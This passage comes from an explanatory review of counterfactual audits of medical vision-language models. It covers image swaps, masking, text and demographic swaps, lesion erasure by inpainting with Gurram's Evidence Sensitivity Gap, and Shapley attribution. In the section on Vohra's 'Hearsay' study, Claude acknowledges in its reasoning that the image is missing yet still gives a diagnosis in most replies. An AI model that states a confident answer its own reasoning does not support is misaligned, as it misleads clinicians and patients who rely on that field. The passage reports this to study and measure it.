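MedGemma-1.5-4B, for example, had a UAR of 76.1, so 23.9% of its correct answers changed even though the label stayed the same. Its OFR was 53.5, which gives a premium of 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6.

The premium also measures accuracy on the new films. A changed answer to a yes-or-no question is correct for the new film when the label changes, and an unchanged answer is correct when the label stays the same. Each question has one new film of each kind, so the premium equals sensitivity (the percentage of present findings that the system detects) plus specificity (the percentage of absent findings that it rules out) minus 100. A perfect reader scores 100, while a coin toss or a constant answer scores 0. The mean of sensitivity and specificity is the *balanced accuracy*, and MedGemma-1.5-4B's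 premium corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on the new films.

| System | Category | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (vision only) | Uses image | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2* | 66.0* |
| Gemma-4-26B | Uses image | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Uses image | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
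| Qwen3-VL-32B | Uses image | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Unstable | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Ignores image | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | Ignores image | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | Ignores image | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 | 43.3 |

*\*RAD-DINO can't answer the questions about report sentences. Gemma's premium differs slightly from the value that its UAR and OFR give, because it left some questions unanswered.*

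Lotfinia and colleagues fixed their rule for classifying systems before they ran the opposite-label swap. A system "uses the image" if the 95% confidence interval of its premium lies above zero. It "ignores the image" if no answer changes under either swap, with at least 100 answers tested in each. Otherwise it is "unstable". LLaVA-Med received every radiograph and answered Yes regardless of what it showed. Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the swap changed the label and 13.6% when it did not. The rule therefore classes Mistral as "unstable", which is an odd name for a model that answered No to more than 90% of the questions about findings and kept most of its answers under both swaps.

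Each model stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection of radiographs from Stanford. This was guaranteed for the two text-only controls, but the other models could have changed category. Mistral's premium was again close to zero, at 0.8.

### What a flip does and does not establish

The four models that use the image kept between 40 and 52% of their correct answers when the new film had the opposite label. A model can keep its old answer because it ignores the new film or because it processes the film and misreads it, so these percentages don't measure how often the models ignored the image. The premium therefore can't distinguish a model that makes little use of the image from one that uses it badly.

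A swap also changes the whole image. Lotfinia and colleagues chose the replacement films only by their label for the finding in question, so the patient, the other diseases, the medical devices and the view could all differ. The New York hip-fracture model might well have passed this test, because a film without a fracture would often have come from a different scanner.

The view could be a shortcut of this kind in chest films, because staff usually take front-to-back (anteroposterior) films with portable machines at the bedsides of sicker patients. When the researchers kept only the 680 questions whose two replacement films had the same view as the original, the range of the image users' premiums fell from 22.7–41.8 to 16.1–33.5. The models may have been responding partly to the view, though the smaller set may also contain a different mix of findings. Editing the original film so that only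 the lesion changes would rule out such explanations.

A single premium for each system can also hide large differences between findings. The four image users changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation when the label changed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of them changed only 2.3 to 5.7%. A hospital that wanted a model to detect atelectasis would therefore learn little from knowing that the model was classed as an image user.

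### What the text-only control reveals about the questions

The text-only control mentioned earlier, which beat the multimodal systems Mistral and LLaVA-Med, was MedGemma-27B-text. It answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding is always present. That was 4.5 points more than Gemma on the questions both answered, but always answering Yes would have scored 100%. On the block of 1,400, where No is correct slightly more often, the control scored 46.4%, compared with 53.6% for always answering No.

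These accuracies leave out questions that a system didn't answer. For 251 of the 696 questions about report sentences, the control's output was a request for the image instead of an answer. If those count as errors, its overall accuracy falls from 55.3% to 49.8%, still above the two multimodal models but below the 52.0% from always answering No. The software that extracts the answers also needs checking. When the researchers dropped the instruction to reply with a single word, the software extracted answers from LLaVA-Med's output for only 1.5% of the 452 questions about marked findings, and all of them were the word "No" taken from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

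For a fairer comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues used the 1,976 questions whose correct answer depends on the radiograph and scored them by balanced accuracy, under which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On questions that both systems answered, Gemma led the control by 10.4 points, Qwen by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. These leads are statistically significant but small for models built to interpret images.

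On the report sentences, Gemma and Qwen did not clearly outperform the control. Their accuracy was almost 29 points higher, but their balanced accuracy was less than one point higher. Most of the sentences contain an error, so a model can raise its accuracy by answering "No" more often without getting better at comparing a sentence with a film.

The researchers also removed the radiograph, or replaced it with a fixed noise image or a photograph of a cat. With noise or the cat, Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered No to every question about a finding that they didn't decline. They kept 25 to 41% of their correct answers, all on questions where No was correct. Gemma usually declined to answer about the cat, on the grounds that the picture showed no chest. The vision-only reference couldn't decline, and it reported the finding in 84% of the questions about the cat.

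### Covering the region that a radiologist marked

A swap can't show which part of the film a model used. For the 452 films with a box, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked region with a black rectangle and measured the percentage of correct Yes answers that changed, which they call the *causal grounding rate* (CGR).

A black rectangle is unusual and might change an answer wherever it lies. The researchers therefore also tried control masks, which were rectangles of the same size in two other places. One was in the corner of the film farthest from the box. The other was in the mirror-image position on the opposite side of the chest or, where that would overlap the box, next to the box. The *grounding specificity premium* is the CGR minus the changes under a control mask.

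| System | CGR | Changed, corner mask | Changed, matched mask | Premium, corner | Premium, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

All the premiums are above zero, so covering the marked region had more effect than covering another region of the same size. An auditor who used only the corner mask would overstate the difference, because the corner of a chest film contains little that matters. Moving the mask to the matched position roughly tripled the changes for Gemma and MedGemma-1.5-4B. But if a disease affects both lungs, the mirrored mask can cover real evidence, which makes the matched premium too low.

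RAD-DINO had the largest premium under the swaps and the smallest under the masks. The model may not need the marked region, because it may use evidence elsewhere, such as a second affected area or features of the whole film, including shortcuts.

The boxes are also imprecise. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. For oedema, each accepted at most one of 15 boxes. MedGemma-1.5-4B's CGR of 69.7 on oedema, the highest for any finding with enough cases to interpret, is therefore weak evidence. The three multimodal models that use the image also changed 33 to 58% of their correct oedema answers under the matched mask.

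Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, allows a cleaner comparison because the radiologists accepted every box. For this condition, the CGR was 48.0 for Gemma, 35.1 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 3.0 for Qwen and 1.0 for RAD-DINO. But a rectangle fitted to the heart still shows how wide it is, so Qwen and RAD-DINO may have been able to answer from the size of the mask.

Lotfinia and colleagues also looked at whether a model's confidence could identify the answers that depended on the marked region. All four models that used the image were, on average, less confident in the correct answers that changed under the mask than in those that stayed the same. Qwen averaged 82.3% on the answers that changed and 93.5% on those that didn't, while Gemma averaged 97.9% and 99.7%. The researchers did not test these differences statistically. The differences probably arose because an answer close to the threshold between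 Yes and No needs only a small disturbance to flip. High confidence is not evidence that a model used the finding, and the systems' wrong answers had average confidences of 81 to 98%.

### Giving radiologists the same films

Two radiologists read 200 of the cases, half of which had the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the systems, but the radiologists saw the films at more than twice the resolution. If they did equally well on swapped films, their swap premiums would be about 72 and 64. These are more realistic targets than 100, because software derived the labels from written reports and the radiologists sometimes disagreed with those labels.

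All three radiologists in the study also read 80 films in which the finding was present. They scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answered Yes. A comparison between a model and radiologists therefore also needs films in which the finding is absent.

Masking the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers but only 13.3% of the other's. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B fell in between, at 20.5 to 27.7%. The researchers had told the radiologists to use the rest of the film when a rectangle hid the region they needed, and experts evidently differ in how much they can infer from it. So a low CGR doesn't prove that a model reads films wrongly, and two radiologists are too few to establish a normal rate.

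### Keeping the image and swapping the text

The same test also works by varying the text. In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023), Buckley, Diao and colleagues gave GPT-4-generation models 1,014 medical cases with varying amounts of text. The models' accuracy rose steadily as the text became more informative, but people interpreting the same kind of images didn't improve.

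In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models whether each of 1,000 chest films was abnormal. Half the films were normal. They then either kept the film and attached the text of a patient with the opposite label, or kept the text and replaced the film. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models.

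| Model | Film and text | Text only | Film only | Text swapped, scored by the film | Film swapped, scored by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 68 | 17 | 82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 78 | 50 | 20 | 78 |

When film and text disagreed, the models followed the text about four times in five. In both of the last two columns, the model receives a film and a text with opposite labels, and only the scoring differs. The two accuracies should therefore add up to about 100%, as they do, and the second of these columns is not independent evidence. Restrepo and colleagues nevertheless present the columns as two results, a collapse in accuracy when the text changes and near-stability when the film changes.

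The size of the effect also depends on what the text contained. The paper describes the text in some places as clinical history and in others as the radiology report, which may name the finding. The labels also come from reports, which favours any model that follows the text. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image, so following the text was the better policy on the original pairs. The models also followed the text when the researchers told them to prioritise the image, which is harder to defend. If a hospital filed a report under the wrong patient, the models would probably repeat the error.

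The paper's *negative flip rate*, the proportion of initially correct answers that become wrong, is 66% for Gemini 3 Pro with swapped text. But Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so at least 66 of every 83 initially correct answers, or 80%, must have become wrong. The published figure appears to be the number of flips as a share of all cases, so it understates the effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five earlier reports, written by GPT-5, on body parts such as the brain, wrist and knee. With all five, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, but by only one or two points for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The researchers call these reports irrelevant, but one of the five was for an earlier chest film that contradicted the current one. A radiologist would want that report, so some of the fall may come from a model giving it too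 much weight.

### Changing only the wording of the question

The question can reveal the answer even when it contains no patient history. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of questions about 1,933 video frames from gallbladder operations. An original question might be "What action is the bipolar performing?" A bipolar is an instrument that seals tissue with an electric current, so its name suggests the action. The second version has the same correct answer but replaces the name with a red box, an arrow, a position in the frame or a description such as "the tool used by the operator's right hand".

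After training on the original questions, all five models scored 3.7 to 8.0 points lower overall on the reworded ones. The researchers also tested one of them, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, without images. On questions about actions, it scored 79.4 with the image and original wording, 72.6 with the original wording but no image, and 29.7 with the image and new wording.

Removing the image lowered the score by only 6.8 points, which doesn't settle whether the model could use the image, but the results with the new wording show that it mostly couldn't. The pattern was reversed on questions that ask for a structure by its position relative to another. The model scored 11.1 on these from text alone and 20.3 with the image and the new wording, so it did get some information from the image.

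Shin and colleagues attribute the loss to linguistic shortcuts, but some of it may come from unfamiliar phrasing, because the models had trained only on the original wording. In the four models also tested before this training, rewording changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +1.2 points. That fits either explanation, and with accuracies of 18 to 28%, these models had little room to get worse. Training a model on both wordings and testing it again would help separate the two explanations.

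### Changing a patient's age, sex or race

For a field such as age or race, there is often no opposite label to swap in, so the auditor must decide in advance whether changing the field should alter the answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a case where a model correctly chose a rare tumour of the blood vessels over sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, citing scattered nodules in the lungs and disease in the liver. When the researchers added the sentence "The patient self-identifies as Black", the model switched to sarcoidosis and gave the patient's race as one reason.

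Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, so a slightly higher probability would be defensible. *MedQA-MM* counts the case as a failure because one sentence about identity overturned a conclusion that should have come from the image. But as in the earlier sepsis example, whether the final answer changed doesn't show how far the probability moved. The flip rates in the radiograph audit don't show this either. Lotfinia and colleagues had the probability of Yes for most of their systems but used it to study confidence, not to measure the effect of the swaps.

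If a model doesn't provide probabilities, an auditor can ask the same question many times and compare how often each answer appears. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sending each prompt 100 times. Each prompt falsely stated that a chest film, a brain MRI or a picture of a mole was attached, and asked for a diagnosis. Some prompts gave no details of the patient, while others began with a sentence such as "I am a 65-year-old white man." There were twelve such sentences, covering two ages, two sexes and three descriptions of race.

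When the chest film was missing, GPT-5.4 most often diagnosed pneumothorax for a 32-year-old white man (54 of 100 replies), sarcoidosis for a white woman of the same age (53) and chronic obstructive lung disease for a 65-year-old white man (41). It most often diagnosed sarcoidosis for both a Black man and a Black woman of 32 (77 replies each). When the mole image was missing, Claude gave no diagnosis without a description of the patient, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 replies for a 65-year-old white man and in 5 replies for a white woman of the same age. Gemini nearly always declined to give a diagnosis.

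Vohra measured these changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for two identical distributions of answers to 1 for two with no answer in common. For the 65-year-old man with a mole, Claude's answers diverged by 0.83 from its answers to the prompt without a description. Its answers to three rewordings of that man's prompt diverged from one another by at most 0.08. Like a same-label swap, the rewordings show how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

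These results don't show how much age or sex would matter if the model also had the picture. As Vohra acknowledges, they also don't distinguish prejudice from knowledge of how common a disease is, since melanoma is more frequent in older white men. In either case, the model had no evidence about the patient's skin. In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field, which might be the only field that hospital software reads.

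The prompt's wording can decide the result of such a test. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" for the same 65-year-old man, Claude declined all 100 times. GPT-5.4's replies hardly changed, and it still diagnosed seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in about two thirds of its replies to the description he tested. An auditor who had tried only "skin lesion" would have missed Claude's response to the patient's description.

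## Erasing a finding from the image by editing

Because a swap changes the whole image, a cleaner counterfactual test would compare two images of the same patient, taken at the same moment on the same machine, one with the finding and one without. Such a pair is impossible to obtain, so researchers edit the finding out of the original image. If the model used the finding, its answer should change.

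### Making the second image

*Inpainting* starts from a mask, usually an expert's outline of the lesion. Software deletes the pixels inside the outline and fills the hole to match the surrounding tissue, which makes the edit less noticeable than a black rectangle. Older tools such as TELEA extend the surrounding brightness smoothly inwards. Newer ones, such as LaMa and Stable Diffusion, are neural networks that generate a plausible texture.

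If nobody has outlined the lesion, software has to find it. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that locates the image region behind each phrase of a model's answer, disrupts that region and queries the model again. This method can pick an incomplete or wrong region, in which case an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the lesion.

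A generative model can instead redraw a diseased image as a healthy one. It can work without a mask, but then the generator determines what changes. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be hard to tell whether the new image reflects what the classifier uses, what the generator has learned about how such images look, or flaws in the procedure.

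### COVID-19 markers and chest drains

An early example concerns COVID-19 detectors trained on positive films from one source and negative films from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained one network to make negative films look positive and another to do the reverse. A penalty for failing to recover the original film limited the changes. The networks altered the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also altered the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and the brightness of the image borders.

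The detectors reliably assigned the transformed films to the opposite class. This didn't show which alteration had changed their classification, because the generator had learned how the two collections differ, not which differences the detectors use. DeGrave and colleagues therefore exchanged only the side markers between a positive and a negative film. In the pair they present, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell to about 1/280 of the original odds for the positive one. They also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's odds as much, and only four raised the negative film's odds more.

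Generators also learn which things occur together. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found in *RadEdit* that using an existing editing method to remove a pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung, could also remove the chest drain that treats it. RadEdit therefore takes two masks, one for the region to change and one for the region to keep. The rest of the image can adjust slightly so that no visible border appears.

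The researchers erased the pneumothorax from 628 films while protecting the drains from the edit. Their real test set had only 16 films with a drain and no pneumothorax. A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on real films was 17.9% accurate on the edited ones, because it still reported a pneumothorax in most of them. Poor edits could have caused the same drop, so the researchers also tested a classifier that had learned to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain. It was 93.7% accurate on real films and 81.7% accurate on the edited ones, which suggests that most of the edits worked.

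They repeated the test on COVID-19 films. A detector whose positive and negative training films came from separate sources fell from 99.1% to 5.5%, while one whose films all came from the same source went from 74.4% to 76.0%. The test's weakness is that every edited film is negative, so a classifier inclined to answer "no" would do well on it. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, also used generated films to detect shortcuts in a classifier.

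### How an edit can mislead

A model may respond to the edit rather than to the missing lesion. If it was trained on erased images, it can learn that a smooth patch, or a patch where a polyp would normally be, means "absent". Removed pixels leak information in a similar way in saliency map benchmarks.

The edit may also leave signs of disease. A brain tumour can push aside the tissue around it, and this displacement remains after software has painted over the tumour. A model that answers "present" might then be right, although the benchmark counts that answer as an error.

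Finally, a model can improve its score just by outputting "absent" more often for all images, whether or not the lesion was erased. It then marks fewer erased lesions as present, but is no better at telling them from intact ones.

### Gurram's controls

*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) presents a test intended to address all of these problems. It uses 219 images with a lesion outlined by an expert and 288 without one, from colonoscopy, chest radiography, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and the SLAKE set of CT and MRI questions. A typical question is "Is there a polyp?" The model can report the finding, answer that it is absent, refer the case to a clinician, or ask for a better image. Gurram also trained a small model for the task, MedScope-4B, on images with and without erased lesions.

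Gurram erases a lesion by enlarging its outline five pixels and filling the area with the inpainting tool LaMa. The *control edit* uses the same tool to fill the same shape elsewhere in the tissue and leaves the lesion untouched, so the correct answer remains "present". If a model is reacting only to the editing, its output will change for both images.

Such a reaction can be strong. Gurram trained one version of the model on erased lesions without control edits, then used TELEA, a method not used in training, to edit areas away from the lesion in 125 images. The model answered "absent" or referred the case for 43.2% of the intact lesions. Adding control edits to the training reduced this to 16.0%.

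The control edit is some distance from the lesion, so a model could still learn that an edit at the lesion's own location means "absent". To test this, Gurram filled a ring that started two pixels outside the lesion and had the same area as the erased region. An early version of MedScope-4B had found 143 lesions in a separate set of unedited images. With LaMa edits, the model reported 7.7% of these lesions as absent after the ring edit and 4.2% after the distant edit, a difference that could be due to chance. With TELEA edits, the rates were 20.3% and 12.6%, which met the criterion Gurram had set in advance for suspecting a location shortcut.

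Gurram then compared the model with its untrained base, which reduced the excess to 1.8 points. Gurram concluded that training had made the model more sensitive to unfamiliar edits anywhere in the image. This explanation is plausible, but the 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from −8.0 to 11.6 points, and Gurram chose the comparison after seeing the first result. On chest radiographs, the model reported 12 of 17 intact lesions as absent after a TELEA ring edit, so its answers there depend heavily on the editing tool.

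Two further edits were more reassuring, because they showed that the model's answers depended on how much of the lesion was left. When Gurram put the lesion's original pixels back into the LaMa-erased images, the denial rate fell from 86.7% to 7.0%. When LaMa erased only half of the lesion, the rate was 19.6%.

The lesion-free images provide another check because they are unedited. A model that relies only on traces of editing to recognise that a lesion is absent will wrongly report lesions in them.

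### The Evidence Sensitivity Gap

Gurram's main measure is the *Evidence Sensitivity Gap* (ESG):

ESG = P(absent or refer | lesion erased) − P(absent or refer | control edit)

After LaMa erased the lesion from each of the 219 images that had one, the early version of MedScope-4B answered "absent" or referred the case 193 times, a rate of 0.881. After the control edit, it did so 32 times, a rate of 0.146. The ESG is 0.881 − 0.146 = 0.735. A model that always answers "absent" has a rate of 1 in both conditions and an ESG of 0.

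Like Lotfinia and colleagues' swap specificity premium, the ESG can't distinguish a model that ignores the image from one that misreads it. The model reported 32 lesions as absent after the control edit, but it had already missed 27 of them in the unedited image, so the edit explains only five.

The control edit matters most when the editing tool changes. On 125 images, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reported 32.8% of the lesions erased with LaMa but only 8.8% of those erased with TELEA. Despite this drop, its ESG hardly changed, from 0.536 to 0.560. If few of its responses were requests for a better image, it must have denied about 14% of intact lesions after a LaMa control edit and about 35% after a TELEA one. Gurram attributes this to Gemini recognising TELEA's smooth patches as edits.

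MedScope-4B's ESG on the same images was 0.752 with LaMa, 0.664 with TELEA and 0.640 with Stable Diffusion, so most of its ability carried over to tools it had not trained on. Gurram also found that in 41 of the 45 cases where the early version reported a lesion that Stable Diffusion had erased, it placed the lesion at the erased site. Stable Diffusion may have painted something like a new lesion there, but no physician checked those images.

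### What the models reported

Gurram tested nine frontier models, the leading commercial systems of October 2026, on LaMa edits. The table shows four of them and, for comparison, MedScope-4B, two freely available models and a baseline that always gives the same answer. All columns except ESG are percentages.

| Model | Correct when lesion is present | Lesion reported after erasure | Lesion reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
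|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 84.9 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.758 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (MedScope's base) | 75.8 | 42.0 | 19.4 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 0.146 |
| Always "absent" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

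The nine frontier models still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased lesions, although they recognised intact lesions about as well as MedScope-4B. Gurram retested three of them on 150 cases with cautious instructions, worked examples, more reasoning and other changes, and the rates stayed between 36.8% and 66.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported fewer erased lesions than MedScope-4B, but it answered correctly for only 14.4% of the images with a lesion.

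Gurram takes the results as evidence that frontier models often answer from the question rather than the image. The results on lesion-free images count against a simple version of that explanation, in which the models use only the question. Such models would report a finding equally often on erased and lesion-free images, but the frontier models reported one about two to five times as often on the erased images. The two sets contain different proportions of each image type, which may explain part of the difference. The rest must come from something in the erased images, possibly remaining signs of disease.

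MedScope-4B also had an advantage because Gurram had trained it on the same kinds of image, the same task and the same editing tool. On images from other hospitals, its ESG fell to 0.597, still higher than the scores of the three frontier models tested on those images (0.277 to 0.412).

A second external set included 48 films with a pneumothorax, and MedScope-4B missed every one. Its first stage of training had included only four images of a pneumothorax, and 80% of the training questions that named the condition had the answer "No". The images used to choose the final model included no pneumothorax, so the selection process could not reveal the problem. On this external set as a whole, MedScope-4B reported only 8.3% of erased lesions, compared with 31.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, but its ESG was slightly lower (0.393 against 0.435). It reported few erased lesions partly because it also missed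 many real ones.

When Gurram added 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without to every stage of training, the new model found 53 of 100 pneumothoraxes in other patients and wrongly reported a pneumothorax in 5 of 100 healthy films.

### Why caution cannot raise the gap

Gurram also proves a limit, called the *abstention ceiling*, on any rule that turns a model's existing scores into the answers "present", "absent" and "refer". Where the scores for erased and intact lesions overlap, no such rule can tell the two apart.

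Suppose that a model's score for "lesion present" is low, medium or high:

| Score | Lesion erased | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 50% |

Denying the lesion only when the score is low gives an ESG of 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. A more cautious rule that also denies it when the score is medium gives 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The cautious rule reduces the share of erased lesions reported from 30% to 10%, which would look like progress in a table of errors, but it also raises the share of intact lesions denied from 20% to 50%. No rule based on these scores can achieve an ESG above 0.50, which is the total-variation distance between the two columns.

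Gurram screened 270 decision rules on the validation images. Some used the models' existing outputs, while others added evidence from mirrored images, close-ups or a second model. Each rule had to improve both the ESG and a clinical usefulness score on half of the images, then do so again on the other half. Nineteen rules passed on the first half, but none passed on both. With TELEA edits, some rules raised the usefulness score from 0.444 to as much as 0.686, mainly by referring or declining more cases, while the ESG stayed near 0.60.

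The theorem does not explain all of these failures, because new evidence or better training can raise the ceiling. The failure of every rule with added evidence is an experimental result about this model. Gurram also tried CORAL's training method, which uses swapped images, but it didn't improve the ESG. The model could already distinguish swapped images from the originals easily, so it learned little about small lesions from this training.

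### What physicians saw in the erased images

The test works only if editing removes the lesions. Two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, each with one year of experience, read 128 of the images without knowing which were edited. They could barely tell edited images from unedited ones (AUCs of 0.54 and 0.55), but they still reported the finding in 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7%). Gurram's criterion for a successful erasure was at most 10%.

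An edit can therefore look convincing without removing the finding, so a realism check alone can't show that the finding is gone. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes one such check, in which a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 edited and 30 real mammograms and often gave both kinds middling scores.

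The 54.7% also includes the physicians' own mistakes. They reported a finding in 23 of 64 readings of lesion-free images, or 36%. For four of the 13 erased images that Gurram classed as still showing a finding, the question was "Is there an abnormality?", and "yes" could be correct because of some other abnormality.

Scoring the physicians' answers in the same way as the models' gives an ESG of about 0.36, within the frontier models' range of 0.269 to 0.470. The physicians failed to confirm the finding in 29 of 64 readings after erasure and in 6 of 64 after the control edit. The comparison is rough because colonoscopy, where erasure worked best, makes up a smaller part of the physicians' sample. Still, a score of 0.36 probably doesn't mean that the physicians ignored the images.

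The headline range of 41.1% to 61.6% therefore includes reports of findings that were still visible, so it does not measure how often the models invented one. The frontier models together reported the finding 82% of the time on the 13 erased images that still showed it, and 26% of the time (95% confidence interval 10 to 42%) on the ten where neither physician saw it. Gurram had predicted that the lower end of this interval would be above 20%, but it was 10%.

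MedScope-4B's 9.6% is uncertain for the opposite reason. In training, every erased lesion was labelled "absent", even if signs of it remained, so the model may have learned to ignore real evidence. It reported none of the ten lesions that both physicians considered gone, and four of the 13 that seemed to remain. If the physicians were right about those 13, the model missed nine findings.

The results differ by image type. In the table, the physicians' columns pool both readers' results, and the models' columns cover all the erased images of each type.

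| Image type | Physicians, erased | Physicians, lesion-free | Frontier models, erased | MedScope-4B, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 45% | 1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 71% | 14% |
| Chest radiograph | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 60% | 17% |
| Brain MRI | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 46% | 14% |
| SLAKE CT and MRI | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 49% | 12% |

Gurram states that colonoscopy was the only image type in which physicians reported findings as rarely in erased images as in lesion-free ones. By these counts the SLAKE images did at least as well, but the physicians reported a finding in half of the lesion-free images, so their answers cannot confirm that an erasure worked. In colonoscopy both rates were low. A polyp is also compact, so painting over it probably leaves fewer signs than painting over a tumour or a diffuse lung infection.

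Colonoscopy therefore provides the strongest evidence against the frontier models, which found 96% of the 83 unedited polyps and still reported 45% of them after erasure. But the physicians read only six erased images, and they still saw a polyp in 3 of 12 readings, which is above Gurram's 10% limit. The study is also a preprint by one author, who built both the test and the model that did best on it. Board-certified radiologists and endoscopists are now reading a larger set of 212 images. Even if a quarter of the erased polyps were still visible, they could explain at most 25 of the 45 percentage points.

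## Computing each input's share with Shapley values

Removing or swapping one input at a time gives misleading results when inputs overlap or work only in combination. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with an accuracy of 0.85 when given an image and text, 0.80 with the text alone and 0.60 with the image alone. With neither, its accuracy is 0.50, the rate expected from guessing. Together the two inputs add 0.35, and an auditor wants to know how much of that to credit to the image.

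How much an input adds depends on the order in which the inputs are given to the model. The image adds 0.10 if the model has nothing else, but only 0.05 if it already has the text. An input's *Shapley value* is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in 1953 for dividing winnings among the players of a cooperative game.

| Order | Image adds | Text adds |
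|---|---|---|
| Image, then text | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 |
| Text, then image | 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.075 | 0.275 |

Dividing each average by the total of 0.35 gives the image a share of 21% and the text a share of 79%.

Separately, the image adds 0.10 and the text 0.30, which makes 0.40, but together they add only 0.35. The difference is the interaction:

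v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither) = 0.85 − 0.60 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.05

A negative interaction signals overlap, since the model can answer some of the same questions from either the text or the image. A positive one means that the inputs together add more than the sum of their separate effects. When performance is measured by accuracy, however, the interaction can be negative even if the inputs carry quite different information, because accuracy cannot exceed 1. For example, two inputs that each reach 0.80 alone would have to reach 1.10 together to avoid a negative interaction.

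### The formula and its four properties

For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what *i* adds to S. The first is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With three inputs, for example, *i* comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the other two inputs precedes it alone in a sixth.

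Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties.

- Efficiency: the values of all inputs add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set receive the same value.
- Null player: an input that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each input's value is the sum of its values under those two.

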